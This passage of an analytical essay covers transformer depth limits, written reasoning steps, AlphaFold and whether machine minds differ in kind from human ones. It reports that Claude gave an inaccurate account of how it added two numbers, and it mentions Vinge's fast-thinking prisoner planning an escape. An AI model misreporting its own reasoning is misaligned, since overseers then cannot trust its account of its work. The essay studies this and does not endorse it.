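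Suppose the layer has 32 attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights, and each head passes on 128 numbers of 16 bits each. By Peng and colleagues' formula, the layer can't always be right once the lists contain more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, it must be wrong at least one time in six, averaged over all possible lists. A second layer removes the difficulty, because it can look up the profession after the layer below has found the mother. Reading more of the prompt at once would not give a single layer this second step.

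Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended this to deeper networks in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They proved that a network with L layers can't follow a chain of L lookups unless its size grows as a power of the prompt's length, while a far smaller network can do it with L + 1 layers. This is consistent with the doubling method because their version of the problem is harder. Each lookup also requires a number that appears only at the end of the prompt. A language model can't use later words when it processes earlier ones, so it can't join the tables in advance.

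Their theorem needs no unproved assumptions, but it hardly applies to real models. For a two-layer network with the heads described above, it covers only prompts of at least 10¹²³³ words. It shows that an extra layer can make a large difference in principle, but it doesn't establish whether any practical model reaches the limit.

### What writing adds

A model that writes down intermediate results no longer has a fixed depth. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, if it writes down T steps. The network breaks the computation into very small serial steps, one for each gate. At each step it looks up the earlier results that the gate needs, applies the gate and writes down the answer.

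The even-heads rule shows that written steps help, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. Li and colleagues studied transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, however long the prompt. In one pass, such a network can solve only problems in AC0, a class proved to be smaller than TC0. AC0 doesn't include checking whether an arbitrarily long row of coins has an even number of heads. With written steps, the network can keep a running note of odd or even, as a person would. This is easier than the earlier problem of finding a secret group of coins, because every coin counts and there is no group to find. The one-pass limit applies only to long enough rows, and even one-layer transformers have learned to do short rows in one pass.

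Li and colleagues trained transformers on the five-cup problem, on repeated squaring and on computing the output of a circuit. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out their steps, but without written steps they either failed or needed a very large number of layers.

How much a model gains from writing out steps depends on how many it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, writing them adds very little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that computer scientists usually consider efficiently solvable on ordinary computers. They add that running a large model for that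 many steps may not be practical.

Writing out steps is also a slower way to gain depth than adding layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written steps to follow k hops, unless its size grows with the prompt. The doubling method depends on stacked layers, each of which processes the whole prompt in parallel.

Liu and colleagues go further and propose the serial scaling hypothesis, which is that progress on many important problems requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight short rules cover every case. Yet nobody knows a general way to find a cell's state after many rounds that is much quicker than working through them. A system of colliding balls can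 also imitate any computer, so predicting where the balls end up is just as hard in general.

Simulating the folding of even a small protein takes billions of rounds, but AlphaFold predicts the final structure with far fewer. Liu and colleagues allow for such cases. They say that a problem can be serial in general even if most of the instances people care about have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may need much less depth than an exact one.

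One of their theorems is also relevant to AlphaFold 3, which places atoms by diffusion. According to the theorem, if the network inside a diffusion model is in TC0, the whole process stays in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. AlphaFold 3's many rounds of correction may therefore add less serial depth than their number suggests.

### What is proved and what is assumed

| Result | Status | Source |
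|---|---|---|
| One forward pass stays within TC0 | Proved | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| One layer can't reliably combine two long lists | Proved | Peng and colleagues |
| L + 1 layers can be far more efficient than L | Proved, but only for enormous prompts | Chen and colleagues |
| T written steps can replace a circuit with T gates | Proved | Li and colleagues |
| No fixed number of layers can follow five cups through unlimited shuffles | Assumes TC0 ≠ NC1 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
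| Following k hops takes a number of layers that grows with log k | Assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture | Sanford and colleagues |
| Some problems in P can't be made highly parallel | Assumed | Liu and colleagues |

A problem is in NC1 if circuits of two-input gates can solve it with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The shell game is in NC1 because a circuit can combine shuffles in pairs, as in the pointer example. Under the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, computers that each hold a small part of a network of N points need a number of rounds that grows with log N to tell whether the points form one ring or two rings of half the size.

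Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they describe transformers as "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in a single pass, because they assume that such problems exist in P. Merrill and Sabharwal give one example that doesn't need this assumption, a general form of planning in which a program must find a series of actions that leads to a goal. But nobody knows a feasible method for large problems of this type, so the example doesn't show a weakness specific to transformers.

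In March 2026, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* still treated what lies outside TC0 as an open question. AI has settled several related questions since then. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Lowengrub (2026), in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, describes as the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The result concerns circuits that build polynomials by adding and multiplying, so it doesn't settle what TC0's threshold gates can do.

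The conditional entries in the table need some caution because expert agreement on this type of question can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes little more than n² steps. In another November result, OpenAI proved that it takes about n²·²⁵. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the argument that no fixed number of layers can follow the cups would fail, but the proofs about written steps would still hold.

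### What models do in one pass

In practice, models take far fewer dependent steps than their layers allow. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested language models on questions that combine facts they already know, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) The models had to answer without writing anything first. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. GPT-4, released in 2023, got about 10% of the two-step questions right. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

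These models have dozens of layers, so a shortage of layers can't explain why they fail at four steps. Part of the reason may be where they store their knowledge. In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues found that models often identify the intermediate answer in the early layers and use it in later ones. If a model finds the intermediate answer too late, the computation may already have passed the layers that hold the next fact. When the researchers copied internal numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one, the models correctly answered many of the questions they had gotten wrong. Writing out the steps has a similar effect because it sends the intermediate answer through all the layers again.

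In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) reports that accuracy fell as the number of steps rose on a more practical task, answering 301 questions from clinicians about patients' records. GPT-5.4 got 37.8% of one-step questions right and 23.5% of four-step ones, and two other models declined in the same way. Basu connects this decline with the theoretical limits on transformers, but the evidence for that connection is weak. The models also failed on most of the one-step questions, perhaps partly because Basu had cut each record to 8,000 characters. The four-step group included requests for summaries, which are hard for other reasons. If a lack of depth were the cause, written reasoning should have helped most on the questions with more steps, but when Basu let one of the models reason at length, its accuracy declined about as steeply as before.

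A model may also use an unfamiliar procedure on a task that people find easy. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who also traced the question about Dallas, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in one pass. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

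Claude got the answer right, but when the researchers asked how, it wrongly described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from text written by people, and learned separately how to do the sum.

Claude's addition is a clear example of a difference in kind, if that means a different procedure. People sometimes estimate a sum or check its last digit, but they rarely combine the two to get the answer. The procedure doesn't depend on great width, since each path combines two numbers and the last step combines two results. It also doesn't let the model reach an answer that people can't. Towell treats alien procedures, very wide procedures and procedures beyond human ability as if they were the same thing, but Claude's addition fits only the first description.

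### Thousands and millions of steps

Small errors also add up over long chains of steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. This would be true even if the model had unlimited depth.

In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4%. They concluded that such models mostly match patterns they have seen, and that their errors compound as a problem requires more steps. Later models that reason in writing do much better. The study set off a long debate about whether language models can carry out a procedure or only imitate its results.

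*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, revived the debate. The researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles whose length they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added more. Giving the models the solution method hardly helped.

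Critics replied that the models couldn't write out the longest solutions within the space allowed, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution. When critics asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. These are good objections to the hardest cases, but they don't explain why models also failed on tower puzzles whose solutions would have fitted in the space. Accumulated errors are a more likely cause of those failures, and a person writing down a thousand moves would probably make a mistake too.

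In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used the same puzzle to show how far a chain can go if errors don't accumulate. Their system solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They divided the task so that each call to the language model had to produce only one move. Each call received the positions of the discs, the previous move and a description of the strategy. It returned the next move and the new positions, which the system passed on to the next call.

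To catch errors, the system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to contain mistakes. If a single answer is right 99.8% of the time, a run of this length would contain about 2,100 errors without voting. With voting, if errors are independent, a wrong answer would be accepted only about once in 124 million moves, so the whole run would have about a 99% chance of having no errors.

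Meyerson and colleagues used a small, cheap model, and people supplied the strategy. A person following the same instructions at one move a second would need about 12 days, and a few lines of ordinary code solve the puzzle almost immediately. The run shows that a language model can reliably carry out a very long procedure once someone has divided it into steps, but not whether a model could divide up an unfamiliar problem by itself.

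Software tasks test this better, because the model usually has to plan its own steps. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon can complete tasks that take a skilled person an hour about half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

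A time horizon doesn't measure serial depth. A task might take a person 27 hours because it involves a lot of separate work, much of which a machine could do in parallel. Still, programming usually involves many dependent steps, since a programmer has to run the code to find out what to fix next. Running the code also lets a model correct mistakes before they spread, so its chance of success doesn't have to shrink with every step.

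A defender of Towell could point out that every step in these chains is itself a wide forward pass. A model that has written 50,000 words can draw on all of them when it writes the next one, whereas a person has to look back through notes. This is an advantage on long tasks, and may help explain why models did better on ARC-AGI-3 when they kept their reasoning than when they kept only notes. But the million-step run did not rely on it. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call only what it needed for one move, and calculated that larger pieces would have made an error-free run far more expensive. The longest error-free chain therefore came from dividing the problem into the smallest possible steps, which Towell's argument implies is how people lose what matters.

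## The difference between a faster mind and a different kind of mind

AlphaFold could still differ from people in kind even if each of its steps is narrow. Towell insists that it does, and that it isn't "doing what humans do, but faster". Speed and kind are harder to separate than this suggests, because a mind that is fast enough can solve problems that a slower one would not have time to solve.

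### Would a faster dog think like a person?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly thought not. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's but faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in more than speed, though he admitted it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like.

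Even a mind that was only faster than ours would be formidable. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. In one week of the guards' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape.

Vinge gave no argument about the dog, but an example from the physicist David Deutsch suggests one. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch claimed that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it comes free, because it has no notion of making things worse for a moment in order to get out. Real dogs may be cleverer than that. But if Deutsch is right, a dog running a million times faster would just shake itself a million times as often. It needs a different procedure, such as backing further into the bush, and speed doesn't supply one. (Foldit players did have such a procedure, since they tried rearrangements that lowered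 their score at first.)

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could outdo people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and works best on tasks they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. In the summary's example of looking for a fact on the internet, a person who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one.

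Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. They differ in direct reach, meaning what they can do themselves, but have the same indirect reach, meaning what they can do through the systems they build. AlphaFold does only one job, so it isn't a superintelligence, but the distinction still applies. Nobody could predict protein structures the way AlphaFold does, but people built AlphaFold, so accurate prediction was within their indirect reach. Vinge's dog presumably lacks this indirect reach, because it would never try to design a better mind.

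### What a person with a pencil can do

Some people think AlphaFold can't differ from us in anything except speed, because computation is universal. Their argument has two premises:

1. A person with enough pencils, paper and time can carry out any computer program by hand.
2. AlphaFold is a computer program.

It follows that a person can do what AlphaFold does, only more slowly.

The first premise goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed list of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Turing modeled the machine on a clerk calculating on paper, so a clerk can do the machine's job. Clerks make mistakes, but they can repeat each step and take a vote on the results, as the language model did when it solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi.

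*Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a playful message to a mailing list, extends this argument to poodles. Bostrom proposed teaching 20 of them to press a paw in response to coloured lights, copying their brains into an enormous computer and having the copies carry out the rules of a Turing machine. Because the dogs would get bored at different moments, the majority's answer would count, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. If the machine's tape held a simulation of a genius's brain, the poodles would produce works of genius.

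None of the poodles would understand these works. If the universality argument proved that people differ from AlphaFold only in speed, it would also prove that poodles differ from geniuses only in speed, which nobody believes. The poodles succeed where Vinge's dog fails because Bostrom gives them a program that no dog could have thought of. Vinge allowed for this when he added that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up.

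The argument also assumes that the person already has AlphaFold's program. In a conversation that Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, because someone still has to work out which program will do the job. In 2015 a person with unlimited paper could have carried out every step of AlphaFold's program, but nobody had it. The program's millions of learned numbers came from training, which took far more computation than a single prediction.

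A person can also follow a program without understanding its result. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out sensible answers without understanding a word. Someone who ran AlphaFold by hand would be in the same position. They would end up with a list of coordinates but know no more than before about why a particular strand of the protein lies where it does.

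This is a good objection to the idea that a person with a pencil could think as AlphaFold does, but it helps Towell less than it seems to. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding in a computer either. If he was right, AlphaFold doesn't understand proteins better than people do. Many of his critics reply that the man, the rules and the paper together form a system that understands Chinese. On their view, a person running AlphaFold by hand would be part of a system that understands proteins, though the person wouldn't understand them.

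### Two hundred million years by hand

The universality argument also ignores how long the work would take. By Jumper and colleagues' timing, AlphaFold 2 takes about 66 seconds over a protein of 384 residues on one V100, a type of graphics chip. Turning this into a time for a person takes two assumptions:

- The chip completes ten trillion (10¹³) arithmetic operations a second.
- A person takes ten seconds over each operation and never stops to eat or sleep.

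The chip then does 66 × 10¹³ = 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would take the person 6.6 × 10¹⁵ seconds. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the calculation would take the person roughly 200 million years.

Both assumptions are approximate. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, and if this one ran at only a tenth of the assumed rate, the answer would drop to about 20 million years. But most people need more than ten seconds to multiply two long decimals, which would raise the answer. No reasonable assumptions bring it near a human lifetime. In 80 years of non-stop work, a person would do as many operations as the chip does in 25 millionths of a second. Even Vinge's prisoner, thinking a million times faster than normal, would need about 200 years for one protein.

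If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, they would finish in nine or ten days. In practice they would take longer, because AlphaFold's rounds have to happen in order and people would spend most of their time passing results to one another. Still, the task suits a collective superintelligence, because each round consists of a huge number of small, independent calculations.

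The reasoning behind the estimate would also put people's own brains out of their reach, so it doesn't prove that AlphaFold is far beyond them. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells. Doing one operation per synapse by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 32 million years. People recognise a friend in well under a second, though nobody could calculate on paper what their brain does in that time.

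So the figure of 200 million years mostly reflects how slow conscious arithmetic is, and doesn't show that the brain lacks the capacity for a computation on AlphaFold's scale. But people can't load AlphaFold's learned numbers into the part of the brain that recognises faces. They can only train that part by experience, and no amount of practice with proteins has yet made anyone nearly as accurate as AlphaFold.

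### When cost matters as much as principle

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that the time a program takes is more than a practical detail, even when a person could carry out the program in principle. The difference between 10 and 20 seconds may not interest a philosopher, but some differences in quantity are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in quality. Aaronson compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book, and writing down a thousand-digit number with counting up to it.

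Computer scientists care most about how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of the problem. For a polynomial method, it grows like a fixed power of the size, such as n², while for an exponential method it grows like 2ⁿ, so each extra item doubles the work. Aaronson likes this distinction because it falls between two less useful ones. The difference between n steps and 2n steps can depend on details of the machine. The difference between finite and infinite doesn't, but it leaves out things we care about, such as whether finding an answer is harder than checking one.

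The puzzle about a secret group of coins shows why the rate at which the work grows matters more than speed. Testing every possible group of 30 coins takes 34 years at one a second. A mind a million times faster would finish in 18 minutes. But with 50 coins it would need about 36 years, because each added coin doubles the number of groups, and a millionfold increase in speed only makes up for about 20 doublings. An ordinary person who eliminates unknowns can handle 500 coins in some tens of millions of small steps, which would take more than a year without sleep. The fast mind would never finish testing all 2⁵⁰⁰ groups. A slow mind can therefore beat a much faster one by using a better procedure, which plausibly explains why speed wouldn't help the dog.

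Extra time helps with some problems that no better procedure can make easy. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which says roughly that programs with more time can always solve some problems that programs with substantially less time can't. The proof uses a program that receives the text of another program, n symbols long, and runs that program on that same text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If the other program outputs yes or no within that time, the first program outputs the opposite.

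No program that always finishes within the limit can give all the same answers as the contrary program, which takes somewhat more time. Suppose a faster program did. If we give the contrary program the text of this faster program, it runs the faster program and gives the opposite answer, so the two disagree.

It follows that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. One is working out which player can force a win from a given chess position, when the board can be any size and games can last indefinitely. A faster mind can therefore meet a deadline that a slower one would miss, even if both use the best possible method. But the theorem applies to people and machines alike, so these problems are hard for both.

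AlphaFold's own calculation grows polynomially, so it isn't of this type. In a triangle update, it goes through every residue for each pair, so a protein twice as long takes about eight times as many products. The person with the pencil is slower by a factor of about 10¹⁴ whatever the length of the protein. Such a fixed factor isn't a difference in kind by the strict standard of complexity theory, but it surely is by Aaronson's broader standard, because no person can live 200 million years.

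The time and memory a task takes can also show that two systems with the same answers use different procedures. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes a child who multiplies 771 by 81, knowing 7 × 8 by heart and working out the rest. A child who had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers would look up the answer, 62,451. But a table of all products of two 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, while the school method needs only 400 single-digit multiplications and some adding. Anyone who reliably gets such products right must be calculating. Similarly, AlphaFold may have memorised some structures, but it can't hold a table of all proteins, because there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of just 100 residues.

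### Deutsch's stronger claim

Deutsch goes further than the universality argument and claims that people can understand anything that anyone can understand. *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch's book of 2011, gives the argument as a reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes the passage. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

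1. Brains and computers can all run the same programs, so they differ only in speed and memory.
2. People can add speed and memory with tools. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."
3. If something remained beyond us even with unlimited speed and memory, part of the world would have no explanation that people could grasp.
4. To believe in such a thing is no better than believing in the supernatural.

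In the interview with Patel, Deutsch grants that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. He thinks such limits come from the hardware, so people can fix them. In Walker's conversation, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that we may learn little about what anyone will actually build or do from what is possible with unlimited time and computing power.

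The fourth step is the weakest. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it. It has an explanation that is beyond them. Deutsch needs a reason to think that people, unlike chimpanzees, have no such gaps, and his reason is that people made a single jump to being able to explain anything. The growth of science is some evidence for this, since nothing in our ancestors' lives required them to understand atoms. But having explained a great deal can't show that we can explain everything, and as a participant in the online discussion points out, a person can't list the ideas that no person can think of.

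It is also unclear who does the understanding when people use tools to think. Deutsch says that if other beings had some specialised brain circuit that we lack, we could add a device to our brains to do the same job. Another participant accepts this but compares it to growing up. They say that in kindergarten they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but wouldn't have known what the symbols were for. Likewise, a future version of them with a much larger brain might understand anything and still be unable to explain it to their present self.

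Deutsch applies the same reasoning to apes, saying that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could in principle give it a human intellect. This is much like rewiring Vinge's dog. If we allow changes this large to a brain, "people can understand anything" becomes a claim about what people could turn into. It may be true, but it wouldn't reassure someone asking whether a biologist can understand a machine's reasoning this year. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble, and calls it a philosophical theory.

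Deutsch would reject Towell's comparison for another reason. He thinks the ability to create explanations makes something a mind like ours, and AlphaFold produces coordinates without explaining them. By that standard, AlphaFold differs from people in kind, but only because it lacks that ability.

### Four meanings of "different in kind"

People who say that a machine differs from us in kind may mean that it follows a different procedure, reaches results we couldn't reach in any feasible time, produces results we couldn't understand, or makes different mistakes. A machine can differ from us in some of these ways but not others.

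A pocket calculator usually multiplies with circuits that shift and add zeros and ones, which isn't how people learn to multiply at school. It also makes different mistakes. It never fails to carry a digit, but a simple one gives 0.9999999 when you divide 1 by 3 and multiply the result by 3. Yet a person can do the same multiplication in a few minutes and fully understand the answer.

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same general design, and the two species probably see and remember in much the same way. Researchers disagree about whether human reasoning is a new procedure or an enlarged version of what chimpanzees do. But no chimpanzee could discover quantum theory, and as far as anyone knows, none could understand it even after years of teaching.

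A person can also understand a result without being able to find it. Šekrst and Skansi imagine a conference with 400 philosophers, 100 beds and a list of pairs who refuse to stay together. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible groups of 100 (not 3 × 10²⁷, as they write), too many for anyone to try them all. If a machine produced a group with no such pair, a person could check its 4,950 pairs against the list in an afternoon.

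| Meaning of "different in kind" | Calculator compared with a person | Person compared with a chimpanzee | AlphaFold compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different procedure | Yes | Disputed | Yes, compared with deliberate reasoning |
| Result out of feasible reach | No | Yes | Yes by hand, no with a computer |
| Result impossible to understand once given | No | Yes | No |
| Different mistakes | Yes | In part | Yes |

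AlphaFold's entries are closer to the calculator's than to those in the chimpanzee column. Biologists can read a structure that AlphaFold predicts just as they read one from a crystal, and they use it for the same purposes. Whether they can follow how the network arrived at it is a separate question. AlphaFold differs from the calculator mainly in how feasible its task is for people, which depends on the tools they may use. Aaronson asks in a footnote why pencil and paper should count as help when a computer doesn't. If a computer does count, people can already do what AlphaFold does by running it. Without any tools, most people couldn't do long division of large numbers either.

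A different procedure isn't enough to support Towell's worry about control, since Claude used one even to add 36 and 59. Humans would have to be in a position closer to that of a chimpanzee, who can't follow quantum theory however slowly someone explains it. AlphaFold doesn't provide an example of a result that is beyond humans in this way.

### Strange mistakes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a more careful way to say that AI is unlike us. They call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like a typical person and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A mind can be outwardly familiar, because it behaves as a person would, but inwardly strange, because different processes produce that behavior. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest intelligence we have encountered. A strange mind in this sense isn't necessarily better than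 ours or impossible for people to understand.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely mainly on evidence from mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gives it the wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see, so the program is using real information, but not the information that people use. Some critics conclude from such mistakes that these programs understand nothing. But people also make absurd mistakes, as optical illusions show, and nobody takes these as proof that people lack general intelligence.

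These invisible features are better evidence for Towell's view than the essay's own examples, because machines pick up these patterns and people miss them. But they don't show that the machine relates more things at once. Human vision also takes in many things at once, and the machine, like a bat hearing echoes, may just be sensitive to differences too faint for us.

A strange mistake doesn't always come from a strange way of reasoning. The Go networks' trouble with rings of stones may well have come from their training. People with different training make different mistakes too. A doctor and an engineer may misread the same graph in different ways without having different kinds of mind.

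### Whether one scale can hold both

If all minds belong on a single scale of ability, AlphaFold could be further along it at some tasks without being a different kind of mind. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call this view Intelligence Realism, which holds that intelligence is one universal capacity that can be measured in any system. They contrast it with Intelligence Pluralism, which holds that intelligence is a collection of abilities that no single measure can capture. They argue that researchers usually don't say which view they hold, although it shapes how they interpret evidence. A realist may take a ridiculous error as a sign of low intelligence, while a pluralist may see it as one weakness among many strengths.

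According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are both realists of this sort, at least roughly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a machine that starts far below the human level of general ability, reaches it, and eventually surpasses all of humanity combined. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that narrow AI systems could "manage and consider thousands of variables simultaneously". He listed this alongside their speed but still placed them below people, because each could do so few things. The idea that AI can consider a great many things at once is therefore an old one, and someone can accept it without concluding that machines have a different kind of intelligence.

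Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that any such scale depends on arbitrary weights. Suppose system A scores 90 on predicting proteins and 40 on conversation, while system B scores 60 and 80. If the two tasks count equally, B scores higher, 70 to 65. If predicting proteins counts for 70%, A scores higher, 75 to 66. No fact about A or B determines which weights are right, and real minds have thousands of abilities to weight.

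A single scale still works in some cases. If a third system scores 95 and 85, it beats both A and B whatever the weights are. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest, so it would rank above them on almost any sensible scale. The objection is much stronger against ranking AlphaFold, which can't hold a conversation, or current language models, which are better than people at some things and worse at others.

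But we couldn't use even a perfect scale to determine whether two minds differ in kind, because it would measure only how well they perform. A child and a calculator can get the same mark on an arithmetic test using different methods.

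## Whether people can follow results they could not have found

Towell's last step, step 7, is that people can't follow AlphaFold's reasoning. "Follow" could mean checking that a result is right, following the steps that lead to it, or understanding why it holds, and doing one doesn't guarantee the others. Anyone can check by multiplying that 8,633 is 89 × 97 without knowing how somebody found the factors. A student can agree with every line of a proof and be unable to say why the theorem is true, or to adapt the proof to a similar problem. Towell grants that people can check AlphaFold's structures, so step 7 depends on whether they can follow the steps and understand why the results hold.

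### Easy steps in an unreadable proof

Suppose someone wants to colour the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum x + y = z has all its numbers in one colour. Say 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5, both 3 and 5 must be blue. But 2 + 3 = 5, and all three are now blue, so the colouring is impossible. (Starting with 1 blue only swaps the colours.)

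In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this kind of reasoning to solve the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no three with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so their program split the problem into about a million cases and, in each one, worked out which colours the earlier choices forced. This took about two days on 800 processors.

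The proof, which a second program checked, takes up almost 200 terabytes. Every step is about as easy as the ones above, but a person reading 20 characters a second without a break would need more than 300,000 years to read it all.

Even someone who lived long enough to read the proof would not learn why the colouring fails at 7,825. That number is the largest member of seven triples, including (625; 7,800; 7,825) and (5,180; 5,865; 7,825). It has no colour left only if the two smaller numbers are both red in one of these triples and both blue in another. The proof shows that this happens in every valid colouring of the numbers below 7,825, but it does so by going through the cases. Each triple involves only three numbers, so the proof is unreadable because it is long, not because a reader would have to hold too much in mind at once. There is no hidden insight in the program either, since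 it only went through the cases.

### Results that people soon simplified

The triples problem is an instance of 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Each triple supplies two conditions: its numbers can't all be red, and they can't all be blue. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster method and a computer-checked proof. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that one of its models had independently found the core of such a method without human input.

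Many computer scientists had believed the hypothesis, and a large body of work depended on it. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could apparently simplify a proof whose method they had failed to find for decades. But a researcher can now simplify a proof with the help of an AI, so a shorter proof doesn't show how well its author understands it.

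A month later OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls it one of the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. On an ordinary cube, which has six faces, a path of at most three edges joins any two corners. The conjecture said that the number of edges needed to join any two corners never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. The disproof also passed a computer check. Unlike the triples proof, it produces shapes that break the rule, and people can study how those shapes work.

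### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is the most important result of the autumn and the hardest to follow. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of exactly ½. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which extends this claim to a larger family of functions.

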